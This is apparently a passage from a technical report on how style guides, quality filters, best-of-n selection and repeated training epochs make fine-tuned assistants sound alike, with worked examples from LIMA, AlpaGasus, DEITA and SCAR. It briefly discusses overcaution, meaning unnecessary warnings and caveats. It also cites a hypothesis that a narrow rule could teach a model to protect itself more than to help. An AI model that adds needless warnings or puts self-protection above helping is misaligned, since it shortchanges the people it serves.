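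Zhou and colleagues also edited other people's writing. They took 200 articles from wikiHow, a site of how-to guides, and changed the typical opening "This article..." to "The following answer...". This substitution could give up to a fifth of all the demonstrations the same opening words. A model that imitated the demonstrations faithfully would use that opening when answering how-to questions. No wikiHow contributor wrote those words, so an auditor who compared only the writers would not find out where the model got them.

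The researchers wrote 20 percent of the answers in LIMA's demonstrations, but their answers average 334 tokens and make up only about 10 percent of the answer text. The much longer wikiHow articles make up 53 percent. The researchers' tone may still dominate in ordinary conversation, because the mixture a model learns depends on the prompt, and a casual question is more like the researchers' own prompts than like the title of a how-to guide.

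Zhou and colleagues chose a uniform style partly because of their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the idea that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and ability in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with users. If that is right, the house style is most of what SFT teaches. Olmo 3's large gain in maths after SFT doesn't fit the claim about ability well, but the claim about format has more support. LIMA could hold a conversation to some extent without being fine-tuned on any, and Zhou and colleagues report that adding 30 handwritten conversations improved this dramatically. A rule may therefore change how a model behaves even if it affects few demonstrations.

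They also report that the consistent format generally improved performance in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. They guess that acknowledging the question first helps the model to reason, much as a prompt to think step by step does. Better performance is not a measure of variety, but it is a reason a developer might impose a uniform style on purpose.

InstructGPT's judges had nearly the opposite instruction on openings, which was to favour answers that don't repeat information from the question. If a company trained a model on demonstrations like LIMA's and then used judges with InstructGPT's instructions, restated questions would probably become more common during SFT and less common during preference training. Someone who looked only at the finished assistant might see no sign of either rule.

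### Published descriptions of an assistant's voice

Some companies now publish descriptions of how they want their assistants to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, released in January 2026, describes a curious, warm, direct and playfully witty character for its assistant, Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to keep the same values and core identity everywhere but adapt its tone, for instance by being more playful in casual conversation and more precise on technical subjects.

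Kilcher and colleagues told the people who ranked answers for OpenAssistant to penalise any without adequate warnings, whereas Anthropic lists unnecessary warnings, disclaimers and caveats among Claude's possible faults, along with moralising and vagueness. The two positions are compatible in principle, since a warning can be adequate without being excessive, but the first encourages writers and judges to favour more warnings than the second does. Their guidance on opinions is much more similar. Anthropic wants Claude by default to keep its personal views on contested political topics to itself. Assistants can come to sound alike on such topics because their developers made similar rules, even if they have no writers or teacher models in common.

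OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a formal framework for model behaviour. When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it summarised the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and said it could be adapted. That version also had default guidance on formatting, such as when to use bullet points. The relevant version for a diagnosis is the one in force when OpenAI trained the assistant, which may not be the latest.

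Companies publish descriptions of how they want their assistants to behave, but often disclose little about how those descriptions affect training. Anthropic calls Claude's constitution a crucial part of its training process. The constitution mentions training "on documents like this one", which suggests that the text is itself training material. Some outside evidence supports this. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt. Amanda Askell, the constitution's primary author, then confirmed that Anthropic had used the document in training. None of this shows how much of Claude's style comes from the document, or at which stage of training. Anthropic also says that it may use some narrower guidelines mainly in training without publishing them widely.

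The stage-by-stage count described earlier can help to distinguish the possible routes.

| How the description enters | Where the trait first becomes common |
|---|---|
| Writers follow it | Raw drafts |
| Reviewers choose drafts by it | Accepted demonstrations |
| The model trains on the document itself | The model after that training, with no matching rise in the demonstrations |
| Judges apply it in preference training | The final model |
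| The system prompt contains it | The product |

If the developer trains the model on the document itself before or during SFT, the SFT model may show a trait far more often than the demonstrations do. An evaluator could wrongly blame the loss or the number of passes over the data. The evaluator should therefore ask for a list of everything the model trained on, including documents that are not prompts with answers.

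Even if a company has never written a style guide, its model can learn the style prescribed by its teacher model's guide, so the auditor also needs to read the teacher's specification.

### Whether an assistant should have one voice

Some uniformity is deliberate, so a developer has to decide how much to keep before trying to remove the rest. Kilcher and colleagues wanted consistent quality from a wide range of volunteers. A company may also want its product to be recognisable and its customers to know what to expect. Anthropic also argues that a stable identity makes Claude safer because its behaviour is more predictable. The company believes that such stability tends to go with good character, but offers no experimental evidence for this.

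Part of the safety argument doesn't depend on any assumption about character. Suppose one writer in fifty gives reckless medical advice, and a model reproduces the writers' mix of answers exactly. A tester who samples 50 answers to a medical prompt has a 36 percent chance of seeing no reckless ones. Rare failures take more testing to find when a model's behavior varies more from one sample to the next.

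But this argument supports consistent conduct, which doesn't require consistent phrasing. Fifty careful doctors can give equally safe advice, each in their own words. Anthropic itself compares Claude to a person who adjusts their style and language to the listener while remaining fundamentally the same.

However, one assistant talks to far more people than any writer does. Anthropic notes that Claude could have an outsized effect on society by nudging people towards its own views, and it wants to avoid "a homogenization of views". This concern is about opinions, but an assistant's habitual metaphors and ways of framing a problem reach the same audience.

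Writing in a common voice also requires some writers to change more than others. The writer in the earlier example who gave warnings in 10 percent of answers had to change at least 80 answers in every hundred to reach 90 percent, while the writer who gave them in 80 percent had to change only ten. The same applies to dialect. OpenAssistant's volunteers were told not to leave grammatical errors in their answers, but a reviewer who takes standard written English as the norm may count the grammar of a dialect as an error. Speakers of that dialect then have to write in standard English, and the training data contains few examples of how they would otherwise have answered.

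Guidelines can also widen an assistant's range. InstructGPT's judges were told to favour answers that did not assume "football" meant American football or "the president" meant the US president. A user who dislikes the default style can also ask for another, but this only helps people who know what to ask for.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether training can make an assistant's conduct consistent without also making its wording uniform. Anthropic gives a reason to doubt this. In its experience, training Claude on even quite narrow behaviour often affects the model broadly. For example, a rule to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this does not serve the person, might teach Claude to care more about protecting itself than about helping. If that's right, requiring a warning in some answers could also affect how the assistant behaves in others. Anthropic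 does not present experiments for this claim in the constitution, so it is better treated as a hypothesis for developers to test.

The case for consistency is strong for honesty and dangerous requests but weak for bullet points and stock openings. A guide can require a warning about bleach without prescribing its wording or its place in the answer. A company may standardise more than safety requires for commercial reasons, and Anthropic acknowledges that its commercial incentive might affect which traits it encourages in Claude.

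### Testing the effect of a guide

Most of the evidence that guidelines shape an assistant's voice comes from documents. Kilcher and colleagues observe that their trained models' answers were highly consistent with the guidelines, but they give no figures for this. Even an exact figure would not isolate the effect of the guidelines, because some volunteers would have been polite and concise anyway. To isolate it, researchers would have to compare answers the same people wrote with and without the guidelines.

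An auditor can mark whether the guide requires, forbids or doesn't mention each suspected trait, then list how often the trait appears in each writer's raw drafts. If the guide is responsible, nearly all the writers should have similar, high rates for the traits it requires and still differ on those it doesn't mention. If the cause is a narrow pool of writers instead, one dominant writer may have a high rate and everyone else a low one.

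Revisions to a guide provide another test. If a rule matters, the trait it requires should become more common soon after the rule appears. OpenAI's instructions changed during the project, and OpenAssistant recorded when each message arrived and let volunteers propose changes to the guidelines through its public code repository. The comparison should include only people who wrote both before and after the change, and it needs a control trait that the revision didn't affect. Suppose warnings rise from 45 to 90 percent, a change of 2.40 in log-odds, while closing offers rise from 30 to 34 percent, a change of 0.18. If the two traits would otherwise have changed equally in log-odds, the rule could account for about 2.2 of the rise in warnings.

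OpenAssistant's volunteers could also write as the user, and the guidelines for that role encouraged variety in phrasing and politeness. If people's styles differ more when they write as users than as the assistant, the instructions are a plausible reason. But the tasks also differ, since a question is usually shorter than an answer and leaves less room for habits such as a closing offer.

A randomised experiment gives a clearer answer. The developer randomly assigns writers to a guide with the rule or an otherwise identical guide without it, and gives both groups the same prompts. New writers are best, because people who already know the rule may keep following it out of habit. Comparing the two sets of drafts shows how the rule affects the writers. To measure its effect on the assistant, the developer trains the same base model separately on each set and samples both models at temperature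 1. If the model trained without the rule still gives warnings 90 percent of the time, although its writers gave them 45 percent of the time, the rule is not needed to explain the assistant's warnings.

The guide is also an unlikely cause if the trait was just as common before the rule existed, or if the drafts differ widely from writer to writer. If the drafts vary but the ones reviewers accept are uniform, the developer should look at how the reviewers chose. They may have been applying the same guide. Kilcher and colleagues, for example, told volunteers to rank answers by how well each followed the guidelines, and writers could earn extra points for highly ranked answers.

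## Checking what quality filtering kept

Developers rarely train on every draft they collect. Reviewers, programs or other models choose the ones that look best. This selection can produce a uniform set of demonstrations from varied drafts, even if nobody edits them.

### How selection changes a mixture

As before, p(y) is the probability that the demonstrators respond to a prompt with answer y. Write a(y) for the probability that a filter accepts that answer. The accepted answers then have the distribution

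p_kept(y) = p(y) a(y) / Σ p(y′) a(y′)

The sum runs over all possible answers and equals the share of drafts that pass. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 30 percent of drafts use bullet points, and a filter accepts 60 percent of those but only 20 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 drafts, 180 with bullet points and 140 without them survive, so 56 percent of the accepted answers have bullet points. A second filter with the same acceptance rates leaves 108 with bullet points and 28 without, which raises the share to 79 percent. An SFT model trained on these answers that uses bullet points 79 percent of the time is accurately reproducing its training data.

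As in the earlier count of closing offers, each filter multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two acceptance rates, which is 3 here. A filter with acceptance rates of 6 percent and 2 percent would shift the proportions just as much but keep a tenth as many answers.

The first filter makes the answers slightly more varied. Two random drafts match on this trait 58 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for two answers that passed one filter and 67 percent for two that passed both. A measure of variety can therefore improve after the first filter even though one style is becoming dominant.

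The second filter multiplies the odds of the favored style again only if it makes a new decision. Running the same scoring program twice removes nothing the second time, but the effects of two different judges with similar tastes do compound. Preference training after a filter also multiplies the odds. With β at 0.05, a reward lead of 0.055 is enough to triple them again.

A filter can also shrink the pool of writers. Suppose ten writers contribute equally, and the filter accepts 80 percent of one writer's answers but 5 percent of everyone else's. It keeps 12.5 percent of all the answers, and 64 percent of those come from that one writer. The effective number of writers falls from 10 to 2.4. An auditor should therefore calculate this number from the accepted demonstrations, not the drafts.

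### Scoring answers with a model

Quality filters often use a language model to score each answer. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of each answer in the Alpaca dataset from 0 to 5, given its prompt, and kept the 9,229 of 52,002 that scored at least 4.5. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the model trained on these answers beat models trained on all of Alpaca and on 9,000 random answers. Three people also compared the filtered model with the one trained on all of Alpaca, using 160 prompts. By majority vote, the filtered model won 63 comparisons, lost 33 and tied 64.

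ChatGPT scored answers in steps of 0.5, and a threshold of 4.0 would have kept about 39,000 of them. About 30,000 answers, or 70 percent of those rejected, must therefore have scored exactly 4.0. Chen and colleagues print five examples with this score from Alpaca and Dolly. In all five, ChatGPT's explanation describes the answer as at least fairly accurate but lacking detail. One Databricks employee correctly defined a bicameral legislature as a legislative body with two separate chambers, but the answer lost marks for not including further information or examples. Another answer listed seven crops grown in California, in response to a prompt for at least seven, and lost marks because California grows others.

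The five examples chosen by the researchers show that a judge asked about accuracy may be scoring something else, but they can't show how often this happened among 30,000. Brevity alone did not disqualify an answer, since "George Washington" scored 5.0 as the name of the first US president. Short answers seem most at risk when more could be said about the question. A filter like this would make long explanations more common in the demonstrations, even if the writers had been split between long and short ones.

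The filter kept 2,996 of Dolly's 15,000 human-written answers, or 20 percent, close to the 18 percent it kept of Alpaca's model-written answers.

Filtering also changed the mix of topics. Of 718 Alpaca examples that mentioned certain programming languages, the filter kept 85, or 12 percent. Because each prompt had only one answer, rejecting the answer also removed the prompt. When few prompts of one kind remain, the model has to rely more on what it learnt from other kinds, which can spread the style of the common ones.

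### Combined scores and length

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, built a more elaborate filter called DEITA. They had ChatGPT improve the answers in 2,000 examples five times in a row, mainly by making them more helpful, relevant, deep, creative and detailed. ChatGPT then ranked and scored all six versions of each answer together, because it tended to give similar scores to answers it saw one at a time. They trained a smaller model to predict these quality scores and another, in the same way, to predict the complexity of prompts. DEITA sorts the dataset by the product of the two scores and works down the list, skipping any example too similar to one it has already chosen, until it has enough, for instance 6,000.

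The quality score therefore favours a particular style. ChatGPT produced the better versions partly by adding detail and depth, so the small model learnt to score these qualities highly. Skipping near-duplicates keeps the topics varied but does little to preserve different voices, because DEITA compares embeddings, which the re-examination of the hivemind study found depend mainly on topic. A recipe and a cover letter with the same layout and tone would both pass this check.

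Liu and colleagues tested each way of scoring answers separately by using it to choose 6,000 examples from a pool of relatively good data and from a poorer one. The table gives the trained models' scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 marks out of 10.

| Selection method | Better pool | Poorer pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest answers | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| ChatGPT's accuracy score, as in AlpaGasus | 5.61 | 4.44 |
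| Learned quality score | 6.19 | 5.67 |

In the poorer pool, choosing the longest answers worked almost as well as choosing by the learned score. Either longer answers in that pool were generally better, or much of what the learned score measured was length. GPT-4 might also have given higher scores to the resulting models because their answers were presumably longer.

AlpaGasus-style scoring did worse than random selection in both pools, contrary to what Chen and colleagues had found on Alpaca alone. To save money, Liu and colleagues scored only 50,000 examples from each pool this way, but the learned score also did better than AlpaGasus-style scoring when restricted to the same examples. The mix of data might explain why the results differed from Chen's. The poorer pool included thousands of examples from FLAN, a collection of language tasks that often have very short answers. If those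 scored highly for accuracy, as "George Washington" did, the filter would have favoured terse answers. The same filter may push an assistant towards different styles depending on the pool it selects from.

*Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) selected training data by length alone. It compared a model trained on Alpaca's 1,000 longest answers with one trained on the hand-picked LIMA demonstrations. GPT-4 rated the first model's answer better 46.3 percent of the time and the LIMA model's 28.3 percent. Human evaluators also preferred the first model to one trained on all of Alpaca in 71 percent of 425 judgments, although they were told to ignore length.

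Most of those 1,000 answers had scored only 3.5 for accuracy, so AlpaGasus would have rejected them. Two filters that choose nearly opposite answers can both raise benchmark scores, so probably neither has identified the only good way to answer. A developer who picks one of them because of its benchmark results is also picking a style, perhaps without noticing.

Zhao and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 criticise and rewrite the 1,000 longest answers. The instructions suggested adjusting the level of detail, adding bullet points or using "comprehensive words". Models trained on the rewritten answers beat LIMA in 59.9 percent of comparisons judged by GPT-4 and lost in 20.2 percent, averaged over three base models. The selection formula doesn't apply to this step, because rewriting can add bullet points to answers that had none. An auditor who finds bullet points in nearly every demonstration should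 therefore check whether the pipeline rewrote answers as well as selecting them.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Some pipelines generate several candidate answers to each prompt and keep the one that a judge scores highest. Suppose 30 percent of candidates use bullet points and the judge always chooses one that does, if there is one. The winner lacks bullet points only if every candidate does. With n candidates, the share of winners with bullet points is

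1 − 0.7ⁿ

If 30 percent of candidate responses use bullet points and the judge always prefers them, the share of winners with bullet points is 51 percent when the judge chooses between two candidates, 76 percent with four and 94 percent with eight. Real judges also respond to other qualities, so the effect is usually smaller. With two candidates, if the judge picks the one with bullet points only 60 percent of the time when just one has them, the share among winners rises from 30 to 34 percent.

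The effect builds up if the developer trains a model on the winners and uses it to write the next candidates. With four candidates and a judge that always chooses bullet points, the second round starts with bullet points in 76 percent of candidates and ends with them in 99.7 percent of winners.

This method is easy to overlook in an audit because every prompt still has an answer. The dataset's size and topics look unchanged, and the evidence of selection is in the rejected answers, which the developer may not have saved.

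### What model judges like

Evidence suggests that a judge's scores depend strongly on presentation. In *RIDE*, Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) put an example question and answer into the prompt of a model without assistant training, then had a language model judge the response. Another model, GPT-4o, had rewritten the same 20 examples in several styles. The "three-part" style has an introduction, a series of steps and a summary. The table shows how much the examples changed the judge's scores compared with no example, on a scale from −5 to +5.

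| Style of the example | Helpful | Factual | Clear | Engaging | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.34 | −0.56 | 0.18 |
| Three-part | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.74 | −1.63 | 0.18 |
| Longer | 1.60 | 1.37 | 0.24 | −1.47 | 0.37 |
| Human-like tone | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| All three | 1.69 | 1.26 | 0.96 | 1.32 | 1.02 |

The three-part structure made answers seem clearer and more helpful but less engaging, and did not change their average score. A filter would therefore keep more of these answers if it scored only helpfulness, and fewer if it scored engagement. The wording of the scoring prompt may matter as much as the choice of judge.

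Scores for factual accuracy also rose with every style, although GPT-4o was only supposed to change how the examples sounded. The longer examples may have encouraged the model to include more correct facts. The judge may also have rated polished answers as more accurate than they were. Hua and colleagues tested examples in prompts, not filters for training data, so their results do not show how often a filter would accept each style.

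These studies are less clear on whether judges favour answers that resemble their own. AlpaGasus used one OpenAI model as its filter and another as its evaluator, so any preferences the two shared would have made the filter look more successful. Chen and colleagues also tried Anthropic's Claude 2 as the filter. The resulting model beat the one trained on all of Alpaca on three of four test sets, which suggests that the gain did not depend entirely on preferences shared by the two OpenAI models. This result doesn't rule out preferences shared by both companies' models.

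Most of these filters relied on GPT-3.5, and a newer judge may have different preferences. Jiang and colleagues found in 2025 that judges agree less with people when answers are about equally good, which is more relevant to current pipelines. As base models and writers improve, more drafts will be good enough, and a filter that still has to discard most of them will increasingly select by the judge's preferences rather than by quality.

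### Selecting for a consistent style

Some developers select for uniformity on purpose. The main study of this approach is *SCAR*, discussed earlier. Li, Hua and colleagues tested whether a consistent style makes demonstrations more effective by training separate copies of Meta's Llama 3 8B on three sets of answers to the same 407 LIMA prompts: human answers, GPT-3.5's rewrites of them, and GPT-3.5's own answers.

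The first seven rows of the table give the standard deviation across answers, so a lower number means more consistent answers. The study uses perplexity to measure how unpredictable an answer is.

| Measure | Human | Rewritten | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 20.5 | 18.4 | 16.1 |
| Length-adjusted vocabulary variety (MTLD) | 4.4 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Words per sentence | 49.2 | 21.4 | 17.0 |
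| Punctuation marks per answer | 63.7 | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| Readability | 28.0 | 19.3 | 21.0 |
| Layout features per sentence | 1.37 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Perplexity | 1.53 | 1.52 | 0.64 |
| Trained model's win rate against GPT-4 | 1.93% | 3.64% | 5.67% |

Rewriting made most surface features more consistent but left the spread in perplexity almost unchanged. Having GPT-3.5 answer directly reduced that spread too, because it tended to choose predictable content. The win rate rose at both steps, while GPT-4 rated the three sets similar in quality. Li, Hua and colleagues conclude that, among demonstrations of similar quality, the more consistent ones train better models.

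The table exaggerates some of the differences in consistency. People averaged 64.5 punctuation marks per answer and GPT-3.5 about 14, and smaller counts tend to vary less. Relative to the average, the spread in punctuation was only about a third smaller in the direct answers than in the human ones. By MTLD, the human answers were the most consistent of the three sets.

A more basic problem is that every consistent set in the study came from a chat model. The human and direct answers therefore differ in authorship as well as consistency, and the judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, may have favoured a familiar style. The win rates corrected for length, and the judge agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but neither rules out such a preference. Comparing demonstrations by one skilled writer with those by 50 equally skilled writers would isolate the effect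 of consistency much better.

The results with other teacher models strengthen this doubt. On the same prompts, direct answers from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 produced a win rate of 6.22 percent, higher than GPT-3.5's, although GPT-4 had rated them less helpful and less correct. The teacher and the judge were both Llama models in this comparison. When Li, Hua and colleagues used all 1,000 LIMA prompts, GPT-3.5 had the higher win rate, at 7.15 percent against 6.80 percent for Llama 2 13B.

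In the coding tests, which need no judge, consistency did not make up for poor data. The smaller Llama 2's direct answers to Stack Exchange questions were far more consistent than the human answers, but GPT-4 rated them 1.70 for correctness, compared with 3.70 for the human ones. A model trained on the Llama 2 answers solved 26.4 percent of test problems at the first attempt, while one trained on the human answers solved 26.6 percent. With about ten times as many examples, the gap widened, with scores of 25.1 and 31.7 percent respectively.

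The larger dataset also gives weaker evidence that a consistent surface style helps. With 944 examples, rewriting the human answers with GPT-3.5 raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 26.6 to 29.8 percent. With 10,000, the rewritten and original answers both gave 31.7 percent, although rewriting still helped when the model had ten attempts. GPT-3.5's direct answers gave 35.1 percent. A uniform style may therefore help mainly when there are few examples to learn from, while the advantage of the direct answers must come from something else, such as more predictable solutions.

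### What the SCAR filter selects

Li, Hua and colleagues used their findings to build a filter. They trained a small model to score GPT-3.5's direct answers above its rewritten ones, and both above the human answers. The training pairs included only answers that met a quality threshold based on GPT-3.5's ratings. The filter scores the answers in a new dataset and keeps the highest-ranked ones.

The filter selects for answers that resemble GPT-3.5's, because that resemblance is what it has learnt to score. This is a narrower criterion than consistency. The filter scores each answer separately, so its scores don't measure whether the answers match one another. A dataset written entirely in one eccentric novelist's style would be consistent but could still score badly.

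The filter's effect on Dolly is a clear example of selection by style. When the filter kept the top 10 percent of answers, the standard deviation of the type-token ratio fell from 31.0 to 23.7, and that of perplexity fell from 65.7 to 39.6. GPT-4's average helpfulness rating rose only from 3.95 to 3.98. The kept answers, all written by people, were more alike but not noticeably more helpful.

The filter's best-known result comes from a collection of 320,000 examples merged from many sources. An open model trained on all of them had a win rate of 3.86 percent against GPT-4. Training on the 2,500 highest-ranked examples, 0.7 percent of the collection by the study's count, gave 4.08 percent, and training on the top 5,000 gave 5.64 percent. The model trained on everything was an official release, which may have differed in other training settings. The results suggest that a small, GPT-like subset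 can match a much larger mixed dataset when a model scores the responses.

When Li, Hua and colleagues trained their filter, SCAR, on the smaller Llama 2's answers without the quality threshold, it tended to choose consistent answers that were wrong or unhelpful. Selecting by length sometimes worked as well as SCAR. In one mixed dataset, this was because one source's answers were always longer, so selecting by length favored that source. An auditor can detect this by comparing each source's share of the data before and after filtering.

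### Whether variety costs quality

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *From Macro to Micro* that training on answers with more varied wording improved models, whereas SCAR's results could suggest that an assistant has to sound uniform to be good. They had a single model, an Nvidia version of Llama 3.1, answer 117,000 prompts, then built training sets of equal size whose answers used a smaller or larger range of words. Models trained on the most varied set scored higher than those trained on the least varied, by about 5 points with 10,000 examples and about 10 with 30,000, on a scale where 50 means equal to a baseline.

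The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Li, Li and colleagues counted only tokens that appeared between 10 and 500 times in the data, which are mostly words with a specific meaning. This leaves out the very common words and punctuation that reveal a writer's style. All their answers came from one model, so the voice was presumably much the same throughout. Both results would make sense if models learn best from one voice that covers a wide range of content. SCAR's finding that predictable content helps is harder to explain this way.

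The benefit of variety is uncertain too. The model that wrote the answers also judged the results, although it rarely reversed GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts. The most varied sets may also have had longer answers, since longer answers have room for more different words. Neither study tested how much quality a developer would lose by keeping good answers from many human writers, which is the most important question about uniform assistants.

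### Telling style selection from error removal

Filters do remove answers that nobody should want. Chen and colleagues' filter gave low scores to an empty answer to a logo request in Alpaca, and to an answer in Dolly that was meant to explain how to make spiced chai but named only two ingredients. Only some of what filters remove is worth keeping, as with the variety that Olmo 3 lost in training. Switching off the filter to get more voices would also bring back the empty answers.

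Removing errors can change the style of a dataset even if the filter ignores style. If 80 percent of answers with bullet points are correct but only 60 percent of answers without them are, a filter that accepts exactly the correct answers raises the odds of bullet points by a third. To isolate a preference for style, an auditor has to compare equally correct answers. People or programs should judge correctness, because the filter's own judge may rate answers as less accurate just because they are short.

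Suppose an auditor has 8,000 correct drafts.

| Correct drafts | Before filtering | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With bullet points | 3,000 | 1,800 | 60% |
| Without | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20% |

Among correct answers, 64 percent of the accepted ones have bullet points, compared with 23 percent of the rejected ones, so the filter selects for bullet points or something that goes with them. Correct answers with bullet points are accepted 3 times as often as those without, which means filtering triples the odds that a correct answer has them. Comparing accepted with rejected answers gives an odds ratio of 6, which overstates the shift. A sample of 200 correct drafts with bullet points and 200 without would place the true ratio of acceptance rates between about 2.2 and 4.

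Answers with bullet points may also be longer, so the auditor should repeat the comparison among answers of similar length. A more direct test is to rewrite the list in a correct answer as a paragraph and score both versions with the filter. If the list versions score higher across many pairs, the list format is raising the score. A person should do the rewriting, because a chat model could also shift other features towards its own style, as GPT-3.5 did with the Stack Exchange answers.

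The developer can measure the filter's effect on the assistant by training one model on the accepted answers and another on an equal number of randomly chosen correct drafts, with the same mix of prompts. The datasets need to be the same size because a smaller one may itself change how the model writes. Both runs also need the same number of epochs. Chen and colleagues write that they trained for more epochs on Dolly than on Alpaca to avoid undertraining, although their table of settings lists the same number for both.

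If both models use bullet points equally often at temperature 1, the filter is not the cause. It is also unlikely to be the cause if correct answers pass at the same rate with and without bullet points, or if bullet points were already as common in the drafts as in the answers it kept. If the filter is responsible, the developer can use it only to reject errors, then choose at random among the answers that pass. This keeps the dataset just as small and preserves the writers' mix of styles among correct answers.

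## Checking how often the data were repeated

When a strict filter leaves few demonstrations, developers often train on them for several epochs, or full passes over the dataset. Most prompts in such a dataset have only one answer, so each further epoch pushes the model towards that same answer again, without another writer's answer to offset it.

### What one answer per prompt teaches

If a prompt has only one demonstrated answer, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1, which leaves no probability for the answers other writers might have given. Repeating the data for more epochs doesn't change this optimum, but it brings the model closer to it.

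The gradient of the loss shows how this happens at a single token. The model gives each token j a score z_j and converts the scores into probabilities:

q_j = exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_k)

If the demonstrator used token t, the loss is

L = −log q_t = −z_t + log Σ exp(z_k)

The derivative of the last term with respect to z_j is q_j, and the term −z_t adds −1 when j is the demonstrated token. The full derivative is therefore q_t − 1 for the demonstrated token and q_j for every other token. Training subtracts this derivative, multiplied by a step size, from each score. This is the update described earlier for the three writers.

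Li and colleagues work through an example with four tokens that have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the demonstrator used the third token, the scores change by −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. These changes add up to zero, so one can break them down into transfers from each other token to the third:

0.4 × (−1, 0, +1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, −1, +1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 0, +1, −1)

With a step size of 1, this update raises the third token's probability from 0.20 to 0.43. Four repeats of the same demonstration raise it to 0.63, 0.74, 0.80 and 0.84, and over the five updates the entropy falls from 1.28 to 0.61 nats. Each repeat raises the probability by less than the one before. Real training takes much smaller steps and changes weights that all prompts share, so only the direction of these changes carries over to it.

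In another of Li and colleagues' examples, training on the demonstration "I like coffee" lowers the model's score for "tea", even though "tea" is equally sensible. In a large and varied dataset, someone else's sentence about tea raises the score again, but a second pass over a small dataset adds no such sentence. Li and colleagues therefore consider the problem less serious in pretraining, where the data are vast, than in SFT.

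### Three outcomes with the same data

Suppose a dataset has 100 prompts with one answer each, 70 in style A and 30 in style B, with the styles assigned to prompts at random. A model trained on it could end up in any of three states. For each state, the table shows the share of sampled answers in style A and the share of pairs of answers to the same prompt that match in style.

| Model | Style A, seen prompts | Matching pairs, seen prompts | Style A, new prompts | Matching pairs, new prompts |
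|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 70% | 58% | 70% | 58% |
| Memorises, but stays unsure on new prompts | 70% | 100% | 70% | 58% |
| Memorises and is overconfident on new prompts | 70% | 100% | 97% | 94% |

The memorising model in the second row repeats itself whenever it gets a prompt from the training set, but across prompts it still uses both styles in the right proportions. Its users would notice little, since they rarely type a training prompt word for word. Only the third model has a common voice. It reaches 97 percent if training multiplies the log-odds of A by four on unseen prompts, which has the same effect as sampling a calibrated model at a temperature of 0.25.

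The training loss is lower for the model in the second row than for the one in the first, because memorising removes the 0.61 nats of loss that a calibrated model incurs on the choice between A and B. The second and third models have the same training loss because they are identical on the training prompts. Overfitting therefore directly explains repeated answers to prompts seen in training, but it explains a common voice only if the confidence spreads to new prompts.

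To have a common voice, the model must also be confident in the same style on most new prompts. Suppose, as a simplification, that it picks the style for a new prompt based on the most similar training prompts. If it copies the most similar one, it uses B on 30 percent of new prompts. Repeated answers to one prompt then all look alike, but the assistant has no common voice across prompts. If it follows the majority among the 11 most similar prompts, it uses B on only 8 percent. A habit that suits almost any prompt, such as a closing offer, appears in many similar training prompts, so it is probably more likely to become dominant than a habit tied to one topic.

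An evaluator can detect overconfidence without knowing which styles to look for, by comparing a model's average loss on held-out demonstrations with the average entropy of its predictions on the same text. The two are equal for a calibrated model, and a higher loss indicates overconfidence. On new prompts, both are 0.61 nats for the first two models in the table, while the third has a loss of 1.05 nats and an entropy of 0.14 nats.

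### Sixteen epochs for InstructGPT, fifteen for LIMA

Two well-known early assistants were trained long after validation loss, the loss on demonstrations kept out of training, began to rise. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's SFT models for 16 epochs, although validation loss started rising after the first. They continued because more epochs improved both reward model scores and human ratings, and they chose the final SFT model by its reward model scores.

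Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA for 15 epochs on its 1,000 demonstrations, but they picked a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 held-out prompts. As training went on, perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange answers rose, and so did the quality of the model's own answers as rated by ChatGPT. Both teams used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to limit overfitting, but the held-out scores still got worse.

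The third model in the table would produce the same combination. Its validation loss is higher because it gives style B so little probability. A judge who likes A and B equally sees good answers, all in style A, and has no reason to rate the model lower. If its answers also become more fluent with training, the ratings rise. Anyone who picks a checkpoint by ratings alone will then pick a late one, regardless of how varied its answers are.

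The rise may have other causes. LIMA was learning the researchers' uniform tone as well as the style of Stack Exchange, and a shift towards the researchers' tone would make Stack Exchange answers harder to predict even for a model that was not overconfident. Neither team reported how varied the answers were at each epoch.

### Repetition as a deliberate choice

Developers who train reasoning models now have a reason to repeat data on purpose. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained the Olmo 3 base model on demonstrations from the set used for the Olmo 3 Think models. They fixed the number of training updates at 51,200 and varied the number of distinct demonstrations. Training on 400 demonstrations for 128 epochs beat one pass over 51,200 demonstrations by 12 to 26 percentage points on two tests from the AIME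 maths competition and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

The table gives averages over the three tests. "Solved at least once" counts problems that the model got right in any of its attempts. It had 16 attempts at each AIME problem and four at each GPQA problem. Token accuracy is the share of tokens in the training answers that match the model's top prediction.

| Epochs | Distinct demonstrations | Accuracy | Solved at least once | Training token accuracy |
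|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 40.1% | 75.7% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 54.1% | 84.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 68.5% | 98.0% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 73.7% | 100.0% |
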